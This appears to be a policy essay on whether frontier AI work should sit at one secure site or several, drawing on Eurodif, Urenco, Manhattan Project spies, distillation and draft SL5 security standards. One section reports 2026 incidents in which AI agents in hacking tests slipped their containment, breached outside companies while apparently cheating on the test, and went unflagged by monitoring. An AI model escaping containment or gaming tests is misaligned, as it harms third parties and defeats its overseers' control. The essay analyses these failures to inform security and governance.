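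They did have to trust France. In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion towards the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of its output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes the dispute that followed the 1979 revolution. Iran's new rulers had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and demanded their money back, while France demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. The two sides settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran got $1.6 billion, including interest.

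By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990, and it never delivered any. Iran kept an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, through a 40% share in a company that owned a quarter of it. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that this stake gave Iran neither access to the technology nor any right to take enriched uranium. By 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividends because of UN sanctions.

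Iran has cited this ever since as proof that it can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. But Iran broke the agreement first, which weakens the argument, and so do the dates. Khan is believed to have made a centrifuge deal with Iran in 1987 and to have begun deliveries around 1989, at least two years before the settlement with France. So Iran was already pursuing its own enrichment when France refused it the fuel, using technology that had leaked from Urenco. Eurodif had protected its own secrets, but that was of limited use once Urenco's rival design was for sale.

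Partners on better terms with France had difficulties too. Italy had committed to buying 23% of the plant's output, but it built fewer reactors than planned and had to pay for uranium it couldn't use. When the plant needed replacing, the partners had money at stake but could not examine the technical risks of the new technology themselves, so they had to accept France's confidential assessment.

### The IAEA's experts on joint plants

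In June 2004, a few months after Khan confessed on television, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an expert group whether more countries should share such facilities. In its February 2005 report, the group judged arrangements by how well they prevented the spread of weapons and how reliably they supplied the partners.

The group saw advantages in fewer, larger plants. The IAEA's inspectors could watch each one more closely on a fixed budget, and thieves would have fewer places to try. Staff from several countries would also watch each other, which would make it harder for the host government to seize the plant and expel everyone else. But the group warned that international cooperation could spread dangerous know-how. It thought Urenco's model suited partners who had already developed their own technology, and Eurodif's suited those who mostly hadn't.

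It did not conclude that the world should have only one plant. Having few plants would be better for security, but a supply guarantee would need backup suppliers. If governments turned national plants into international ones, several plants would probably have to take part, in countries whose politics differed enough for customers to believe that they wouldn't all refuse supply at the same time.

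The group's five recommendations were gradual and voluntary. Governments could back long-term fuel contracts, have the IAEA guarantee supplies (for instance through a fuel bank), convert existing plants to shared ownership, build new shared plants, and make stronger regional arrangements if nuclear power expanded. A binding rule against purely national plants would have required changing the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives its members the right to use nuclear technology peacefully. A rule for AI would not require changing a treaty like this, but there is no agency with inspectors to enforce it.

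The group admitted that earlier attempts at multilateral cooperation had produced no tangible results, partly because of national pride and worries about supply. Later schemes mostly concerned supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists an American fuel reserve and an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Russia.

### Sharing output, decisions or know-how

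The two consortia divided three things differently: the product, the power to decide and the knowledge of how the machines worked.

| Arrangement | Output | Main decisions | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif | Shared by investment | Mostly France | France only |
| Urenco in the 1970s | Sold to partners and customers | Three governments, unanimously | All three partners and some contractors |
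| Urenco since the 2005 treaty | Sold to customers | The same three, with France joining on technology | ETC, but not the plants' operators |

Sharing only output leaks the least but leaves partners the most dependent on the host. For AI, a government without a sealed site could send in questions, or models for testing, and receive answers. The host could cut it off at any time, as France did Iran. A country can stockpile reactor fuel in case its supply is cut off, but it can't stockpile answers to questions it hasn't yet thought of. AI access is more like molybdenum-99, which can't be stockpiled either, so a second supplier under a different government would be worth more than a promise from the first. AI output is also riskier to share than reactor fuel, because a developer can use one model's answers to train another.

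Sharing decisions takes time. Urenco's unanimity rule gives every government a veto over sensitive transfers, and the Dutch, who remembered Khan, debated the 2005 treaty for two years before ratifying it. That pace is tolerable for centrifuges, but requiring unanimous agreement before anyone could shut down a misbehaving AI system would be dangerous, so the partners would need to let the site's staff act first in an emergency. But partners with no say in important decisions can end up like Halden's members, who learned that their reactor was closing after someone else had made the decision.

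Sharing know-how carries the greatest risk because nobody can take it back. Khan needed 16 days with the German designs, and a thief with access to model weights might need only minutes. Urenco's black boxes suggest a way to have several sites without this risk. A second AI site could run a model on locked machines without its staff seeing the weights or learning how the developers trained it.

A second site whose staff don't know how to do the research would keep a service going if the first site burned down, but it would not keep the research going. If ETC lost its designs and its engineers, Urenco's plants could go on running their existing centrifuges for years, but nobody there could design the next one. A second site able to continue the research would need the know-how, which is also what is most worth stealing.

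## Do more sites give spies more ways in?

How much an extra site helps a spy depends on how much it adds to the attack surface, meaning all the people, machines, buildings and suppliers through which an intruder could get in. Each new site adds some, but part of the total would exist however many sites shared the work.

### What grows with the number of sites?

Every site needs its own fence, guards, network boundary and security manager, and a fault in any of them may be enough to let a spy in. Sites that exchange data also need links between them, and the number of possible links grows faster than the number of sites, from three links for three sites to 45 for ten.

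The number of researchers and computers depends mostly on how much work there is, so dividing 300 researchers among three buildings doesn't create more people to bribe. Three sites do give a spy more companies to approach if they buy chips from different makers, but if they all buy from one maker, they share its weaknesses.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project with Tom Davidson, gives a toy example of how a merger could backfire. Three laboratories have 100 staff each. The US government merges them to beat China and funds the new project so heavily that it grows to 1,000 staff, up from 300 across the three laboratories.

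Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a spy steal the model in a given year, and each laboratory's security system has a 2% chance of failing without inside help.

| Arrangement | Total staff | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories | 300 | 8.7% |
| One merged project, same staff | 300 | 4.9% |
| One merged project, enlarged | 1,000 | 11.3% |
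| Three laboratories, enlarged | 1,000 | 14.8% |

On these figures, a merged project is safer than the original three laboratories until it has about 700 staff. One critic objected that a fair comparison keeps total resources fixed, in which case merging should reduce the attack surface. For example, the security team would check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. The table supports this objection, since one project is safer than three at either size. The added risk comes from hiring, so Hadshar's example works better as a political prediction that a government which merges the laboratories will probably also expand them.

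Total staff is a crude measure of the risk, because most employees don't need access to the model weights. If only 50 of the 1,000 had access, and nobody else could help a thief, the enlarged project's risk would fall to about 2.5%. Limiting access would then matter more than the choice between one site and three.

### Would a single site attract more serious attacks?

A single project would probably have more money for security than any of several smaller ones, and closer ties to the government's security experts. But it would be a more tempting target. Forethought suggests that merging the Western projects might prompt China to try harder to steal the weights, and to start sooner, before the new project had its defences in place. Forethought's note leaves open whether theft would become more or less likely overall.

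One critic doubted that earlier attacks would matter much, because a thief who comes early gets a weaker model. Hadshar agreed that this might be so, but wasn't confident that strong security would be ready before models became dangerous, with or without a merger. Part of this exchange is now out of date, because frontier models already pose real risks to cybersecurity and the companies are still building their security. Spies have also begun targeting the separate companies, so a merger wouldn't be what first drew their attention, though it might make them try harder.

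Another critic thought that several projects could never be as secure as one, because spies could target the least secure site and more people could leak secrets. The earlier weakest-site calculation supports this when every site holds the same model. The objection is weaker if the sites hold different things, or if the government imposes one demanding standard on all of them. Forethought thinks companies might meet such a standard if they had to do so to stay in a very profitable business. It also hopes that research will make strong security cheaper.

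The note also treats China separately from other potential thieves. Better security at a single project should stop many weaker ones, but it might do less to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive. A critic replied that making theft harder should discourage China too. That is true, but it seems reasonable to answer, as Hadshar did, that a merger could also make China more afraid of falling behind, and so more eager to steal the model.

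### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was one programme at many sites. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico, while plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. The project also had laboratories in Chicago, New York and elsewhere, and British and Canadian scientists did related work in Montreal. Historians have identified at least six people at these places who worked for Soviet intelligence.

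| Source | Where they worked | Main secrets passed | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | New York, then Los Alamos | Uranium enrichment and the plutonium bomb's design | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall, physicist | Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb's design | Mid-1990s |
| David Greenglass, machinist | Los Alamos | Sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosives | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer, engineer | Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Not known | 2019 |
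| George Koval, radiation safety officer | Oak Ridge, then Dayton, Ohio | Production of polonium for the bomb's trigger | 2007 |
| Alan Nunn May, physicist | Montreal, with visits to Chicago | Reactor research and uranium samples | 1946 |

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on compartmentation, telling each worker only what the job required. This greatly limited what spies could learn. Most workers at Oak Ridge didn't know what their plants were for until they heard the news of Hiroshima, so recruiting one of them would usually have gained a spy little. Koval could describe how to make polonium, but not how to build a bomb around it. Greenglass's sketches were crude because he saw only the parts that came through his workshop. In 1945 Groves refused Nunn May another visit to Chicago, on the grounds that he had already learned more there than any other British physicist.

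Compartmentation couldn't stop Fuchs and Hall, because both needed the secrets for their work. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss problems across their groups, which they had to do to design the bomb. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it sets off a chain reaction. He arrived from New York already knowing about enrichment, so his transfer gave him secrets from two compartments that Groves had meant to keep apart. He had come to America with a British team, and the Americans had relied on Britain to vet him, much as Urenco's partners later relied on the Dutch contractor that employed Khan.

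Fuchs and Hall apparently didn't know about each other. That made both more useful, because Soviet scientists could compare two independent reports and rule out an American trick. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

Four of the six known Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, although Oak Ridge had more than ten times as many people. The sample is small and there may have been others, but it suggests that spies went where the best secrets were, regardless of how many sites or staff there were. Spreading the programme over many sites gave Soviet intelligence more places to recruit, but it also meant that most recruits had less to pass on.

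Redundant AI sites wouldn't have this advantage. The Manhattan Project's sites did different jobs, so none of them could replace Los Alamos. A spare Los Alamos would have needed its own theorists who understood the whole bomb, roughly doubling the number of people who could have done what Fuchs did.

An AI company that knows of no theft may have missed one. American security officers caught none of the six during the war, and Seborer's name became public more than 70 years after he reached Los Alamos.

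### What happened at the AI companies?

An employee committed the clearest recent theft from an AI company. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges that a Google engineer had moved AI trade secrets from the company's network to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. A court has since found him guilty. A former CIA officer told senators in 2026 that the engineer had used the technology to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*.

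A more recent case, at OpenAI, is much less settled. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used by its executives. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed one of its engineers, a Saudi national, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and OpenAI has fired him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

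Nobody has established whom the recordings were for, if anyone. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in regular contact with Saudi officials and had a one-way ticket to Riyadh. But on 24 November the judge set bail at $1 million, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. They asked for him to be returned to custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

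Whatever his purpose, an employee seems to have repeatedly entered a room he wasn't authorized to enter. According to the complaint, he also used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who wanted tighter limits on what staff can access after the arrest. Changing the number of sites wouldn't have prevented this or made it easier.

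AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who described staff warnings to the company's leaders and board that began before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one store, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Groves, by contrast, tried to limit people to what their own work required. The store was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Even a company with one headquarters can give a spy thousands of ways in if thousands of people have this kind of access.

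OpenAI said that the shared store doesn't contain its model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that it invests heavily in security. In August, before anyone found the recorder, an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. It's hard to say how bad the problem was, because the critics are anonymous and the defence comes from the company, though a company doesn't usually divert that many engineers to fix something minor.

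Other companies are acting as if spies were already trying to get in. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its staff. Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Before it went public in November, Anthropic told investors that it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees.

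That last danger grows with the number of staff, and quickly if several sites are hiring from the same small pool of experts. An applicant whom one company rejects can apply to another. Separate companies would need to share their suspicions to guard against this, whereas a single project would have one file on each applicant.

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the same committee that compromised Chinese equipment could become a weapon in a crisis over Taiwan. This testimony is opinion from people who favour stronger measures, and it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model. But it suggests that companies can't yet count on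 the government to cover the gaps in their own security.

### How can a rival copy a model without stealing it?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can collect that too. The weaker model can gain much of the stronger one's skill at a fraction of the cost, though it has its own weights and isn't an exact copy. The technique is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

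In September 2026 a joint advisory from three American agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around American restrictions by using networks of intermediaries and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

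The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement", but the advisory's details are not all consistent. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using a list of American models, but several of those, including GPT-5, came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or combined separate campaigns. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) supports the general charge, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither document shows how much Chinese developers would have achieved without distillation.

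Distillers use the access that companies sell to their models, so closing a sealed site would not stop them. The number of companies selling access does matter. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model, and they spread their requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. A single seller would see more of it. The agencies want the existing sellers to get the same benefit by pooling what they know. They also recommend watching for unusually heavy use by new accounts, and slightly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful.

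Outsiders can't directly distil a model that stays inside a sealed site and never answers their questions. But its owner may use it to train a product for sale, and a rival can then distil the product. Some of the sealed model's ability would then leave the site without a security breach. If the dangerous part is a narrow skill, such as designing pathogens, the owner can try to keep it out of the product. It is much harder to leave out a general ability to write software or plan research, since that is what customers are paying for.

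### How long can a site keep a capability rare?

Even perfect security keeps a capability rare only until somebody else develops it. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, and spying only partly explains how the Soviet Union built its own. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. After Hiroshima, they also knew, as everyone did, that a bomb was possible, and no security could have hidden that. An AI company that announces a breakthrough gives its rivals the same kind of hint.

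The lead in AI is probably much shorter. Legis1 quotes an anonymous American AI executive who told a House committee that claims of an 18-month lead over China were misleading and that the lead was "closer to three months". It surely varies between capabilities. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress in April that China was a "fast-following adversary", which also implies that the US must constantly renew its lead.

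Adding sites shortens the average time before a rival gets the model, and the loss is greater when the lead is long. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing its model to a thief in any month, and a rival would match the model without theft after 18 months. The model would stay exclusive for an average of 16.5 months with one site and 13.9 months with three. If the rival needs only three months, the averages are 2.96 and 2.87 months, a difference of less than three days. Theft would still matter in that case, but mainly because others besides the rival could get the model.

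Most criminal groups and small states could steal or buy a frontier model long before they could train one. Sealing a site well might keep a dangerous capability from them for years if the few other developers able to match it also kept theirs secret. At present, not all of them do. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese models anyone can download perform close to the frontier, and it sees their free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy. Once a developer publishes a model with the dangerous capability, a criminal group no longer needs to break into any site. Even if the American companies guarded one site perfectly, they would gain only the time it takes the nearest rival to catch up and publish.

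## Can the strictest security be repeated at several sites?

No AI company is known to have a site that could keep out a major intelligence service making its best effort. A plan for several such sites therefore involves repeating something nobody has built yet, although engineers now have a draft of the requirements for the first.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for AI security comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level is named for the strongest attacker it should stop. The researchers identified 38 ways of attacking model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive coauthored the report.

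| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
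| SL5 | A top-priority operation by such a service | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each level would probably fail against the attacker in the next row down. Nobody promises that SL5 would hold either, only that it plausibly could.

Leading developers are still preparing for SL5, and a recent breach at one of them sounds much simpler than a top-priority intelligence operation. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but Khan also got into Urenco's plant through a contractor.

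A company's security level can also fall while its defences stay the same. Nevo warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models would increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, so defences that stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one now.

### What would a level-5 site consist of?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the newest detailed answer. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the AI companies. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

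The design places a vault inside an air-gapped network that can link several buildings. The vault, which the draft calls a weight enclave, holds the machines with direct access to the weights. Each vault must fit within one facility.

| Measure | What it mainly protects against | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap, with screening of incoming files | Remote break-ins and tampered data | Waiting for files, no online tools |
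| Rooms built to the standard for classified work | Eavesdropping, including on signals that computers give off | No windows, wireless devices or working from home |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Employees who are disloyal or under pressure | Slow hiring from a smaller pool |
| Compartments | One person learning everything | Less help from colleagues |
| Two-person rule | A lone traitor or a lone mistake | Two people doing one person's job |
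| Inspected hardware from vetted suppliers | Parts that someone altered before delivery | Later access to new equipment |
| Encrypted processing inside chips | Anyone who controls the rest of the machine or taps its cables | Some computing speed, and a long wait for chipmakers |

The security rules would probably slow work inside the vault the most. A programmer normally changes a line of code, runs it and looks at the result. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this in the vault, where every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran. Researchers and AI models doing research could still try out unreviewed code on confined machines elsewhere in the sealed network. But anyone who wants to retrain a model or examine its inner workings needs its weights, which are in the vault, so some of the most useful safety research would be among the slowest.

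The draft also limits how fast data can physically leave the vault. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the outgoing cable carries 1 megabyte a second, copying the weights would take 23 days, which gives the guards time to notice. The same cable could carry more than 150,000 words of answers every second, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary use.

This limit is a serious obstacle for several vaults, however. Developers who train one model in two places have to keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself. At the speed in this example, an exchange of that size would take more than three weeks. The draft suggests carrying encrypted disks between vaults, perhaps daily, but says that training across sites may be infeasible. It also leaves open whether any long-distance link can be made safe from an intelligence service, even with several encryption devices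 in a row. Level-5 sites might therefore have to work largely separately.

Encrypted processing is meant to protect the weights even from someone who has taken over the computer around the chip. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before they leave. Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade chipmakers now to add them.

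Two other parts of the plan may not work at all. Known methods of screening incoming data can't reliably catch what a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model, and private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's help. A patient attacker could still steal a company's weights even if the company followed the draft in full.

### Which costs come once, and which come with every site?

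Designs, software and standards can serve any number of sites. If a chipmaker builds in stronger encryption, every buyer gets it, and a good test for screening software is as useful at the tenth site as at the first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that without common standards each organisation repeats the same assessments and leaves different gaps. The experts consulted for the paper placed standards among the ten most cost-effective priorities, but not among the ten most important. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell security services and could profit from the recommendations.

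AI companies could improve their written safety policies a lot by copying each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. However, these scores only rate written promises, which are the easiest part of security to reproduce.

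People are much harder to share. Under the draft, two people with the highest private clearance would have to be in a sealed room at all times, and anyone without that clearance, including researchers, would need an escort who has it. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time staff after allowing for holidays and illness, so three rooms would need about 30. Distant sites can't share a guard force either, because the classified-room standard requires guards to answer an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying open.

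The amount of power and the number of chips needed depend on what the extra sites are for. Three sites that divide the work of one need roughly the same total as that one site, but if each must be able to take over all the work, they need three times the capacity, two-thirds of it spare. Gekker and colleagues suggest that duplicating hardware may be impractical except for critical infrastructure.

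Extra sites can look like good value because they share some costs. To use invented figures, if the shared work cost $2 billion and each site another $1 billion, one site would cost $3 billion and three would cost $5 billion. Reliable figures may not exist yet. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for a small pilot of secure facilities for running models, partly to find out what they would cost. Staffing is a separate limit, because money can't quickly produce more people with both the right skills and a clean record.

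Sharing designs also raises β, the fraction of failures that affect every site at once. The draft standard addresses this on a small scale by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities. Governments could apply the same rule to whole sites by using different chips and software in each, but they would lose much of the saving from shared designs.

### One vault for several teams, or several full sites?

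A government could pursue several lines of research without building a second high-security site. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a single American project with a separate team for each approach to AI safety, because nobody knows which approach will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked promising. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to create such a project.

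How much a shared vault saves depends on where the teams work. If they all work in one compound, they can share its guards, cleared staff and inspectors. If they work in three cities, each office with access to the sealed network needs its own secure rooms and cleared people, since the draft makes no exception for rooms that contain only desks. The project would then save on the machines and power for two more vaults, but not on most of the people.

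The teams would also depend on whoever runs the vault. That manager decides whose program gets tested first and whose experiment gets the chips, so an unpopular idea could wait a long time. A fire, a seizure or an order to stop would halt everybody's work on the weights at once. Three full sites avoid this, but they add two more vaults to guard and perhaps triple the number of people who know the most valuable secrets.

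Those secrets are harder to protect than the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, research insights are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some can leak through a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen. RAND counts 44 ways to obtain them and proposes a separate five-level scale.

A site that only runs finished models would be much easier to repeat. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built level-5 facility with fixed software, limited connections and devices that let data pass in only one direction. These restrictions would severely hamper research, but they suit a site that only answers questions with an unchanging model. Like Urenco's later plants, several such sites could operate without their staff knowing how to make the next model, though research would still have a single point of failure.

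### The agents that got out in 2026

RAND's levels describe thieves getting in. In 2026 the more visible failures were of AI agents getting out.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had been taking an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Gioino reports that they were trying to cheat on the test and later turned out to have breached a second company.

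In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. In September, OpenAI reported another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

The incidents show that both developers were running tests that needed a sealed site without having one. Few organisations have more to spend on containment than these two, so money alone evidently isn't enough. Neither company was using the strictest containment, so the incidents aren't evidence that it fails. A true air gap would probably have kept the agents away from other companies, though not from the machines inside the site.

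In the first case, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing, and the victim was the first to announce the attack. An air-gapped site would have no outside victim to raise the alarm, so agents there could misbehave for longer unless the site's own monitoring was much better than OpenAI's.

Having two separate companies also did not prevent a similar failure at both. Each tested its models' hacking skills with some of its usual protections missing, and each lost control of the models. If the whole industry tests its models this way, a third company would be likely to make the same mistake. Both failures came from a habit, which could persist even if the work moved to separate compounds with different owners.

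The draft SL5 standard doesn't yet fill this gap. Many of its defences against spies would also hinder a misbehaving model, but Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at such models for later versions. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' plans for preventing loss of control were badly underdeveloped and mostly described research still to be done. OpenAI now describes a layered approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It confines models to isolated environments during research and monitors them closely when staff use them.

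In Washington, the incidents added to pressure for binding rules. In September senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted the power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Consumer Reports cited the escapes and asked for government standards and compulsory independent audits. They opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

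The power to block a model's release wouldn't have stopped these incidents, since the models involved were still in testing. The audits would need to cover testing and internal use, as requested in the letter.

### Grading AI like reactors and germs

On 17 November 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed stricter safeguards for more dangerous AI. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (Targeted News Service, 2026), would give federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to jointly define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

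Kelly uses the biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities as models. The department sorts its facilities by how far serious harm from an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only close by. The initial category is based on the amount of radioactive material present, which anyone with the right instruments can check.

AI has no such quantity to measure. A model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and testers may miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools. Officials would have to grade a model on test results, and some of the tests would be dangerous enough to need a sealed site. A grade could also go out of date, whereas the danger from a kilogram of plutonium stays the same from year to year.

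Governments may also grade the same model differently, as they already do with some viruses. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, included its own principles for grading AI risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). If China's top level doesn't match another country's, a project that needs a sealed site in one might be ordinary work in the other.

Still, some scale of this kind seems necessary to decide how many sealed sites to build. One or two may be enough if the top level covers only a handful of models and experiments. But if cautious officials put every new frontier model at that level, each company will need its own site or have to wait for space at a shared one, and the pressure to open more sites will grow.

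Kelly would also station federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while a model was still under development, which would have been the right time to catch the problems of 2026. His plan also includes civil liability, but for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could have to pay for the harm.

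Every site would also need examiners who understand frontier models well enough to notice what the developers missed, and AI companies are already competing to hire such people.

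## Do independent labs catch errors that one lab misses?

The people best able to spot a developer's mistakes often work for its rivals. A second laboratory can check the first one's work, and it may succeed with an approach the first rejected. Both benefits depend on researchers at the two laboratories thinking differently, and working at separate sites doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Several cheap attempts or one large bet?

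The economic case for parallel research comes from a study of weapons development, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959). Nelson asked when the US Air Force should pay for several competing projects with the same aim. Parallel work looked best when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach would succeed, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Nelson noted that the early work also has to reveal a good deal about which approach is best. He developed the argument in a 1961 journal article.

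Suppose four approaches to a safety problem each have a 25% chance of working. An early trial costs $10 million and shows whether an approach works. Full development costs $200 million.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Develop one approach without a trial | $200 million | 25% |
| Try all four at once, then develop one that works | $177 million | 68% |
| Try them one at a time until one works, then develop it | $164 million | 68% |

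The trials pay for themselves because nobody spends the $200 million unless one of them succeeds. Running them one at a time saves another $13 million but could take four times as long, so running them in parallel makes sense only if time is short. The trials also need to be cheap. If each cost $150 million, trying all four at once would cost $737 million on average, which only a very valuable result could justify. Researchers can often test a safety method cheaply on a small AI model, but a method that works there may fail on a large one, and a trial on a frontier model costs far more.

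The 68% also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, with no research equivalent of a common-mode failure. Suppose instead that all four rest on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and that each approach has a 50% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each still has a 25% chance of success, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47%.

One laboratory could run all four trials, so the argument for separate laboratories also requires a reason to think that a single management would neglect some of the approaches. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is among those who argue for separate laboratories in AI.

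### Parallel routes to the atomic bomb

In 1942 the leaders of the American bomb programme had five candidate methods for making bomb material. Three enriched uranium, using centrifuges, porous membranes or powerful magnets, and two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The leaders soon dropped centrifuges, which were having mechanical trouble, but built full-scale plants for the other two enrichment methods, as well as the plutonium reactors at Hanford. In 1944 they added a fourth enrichment method, which used heat.

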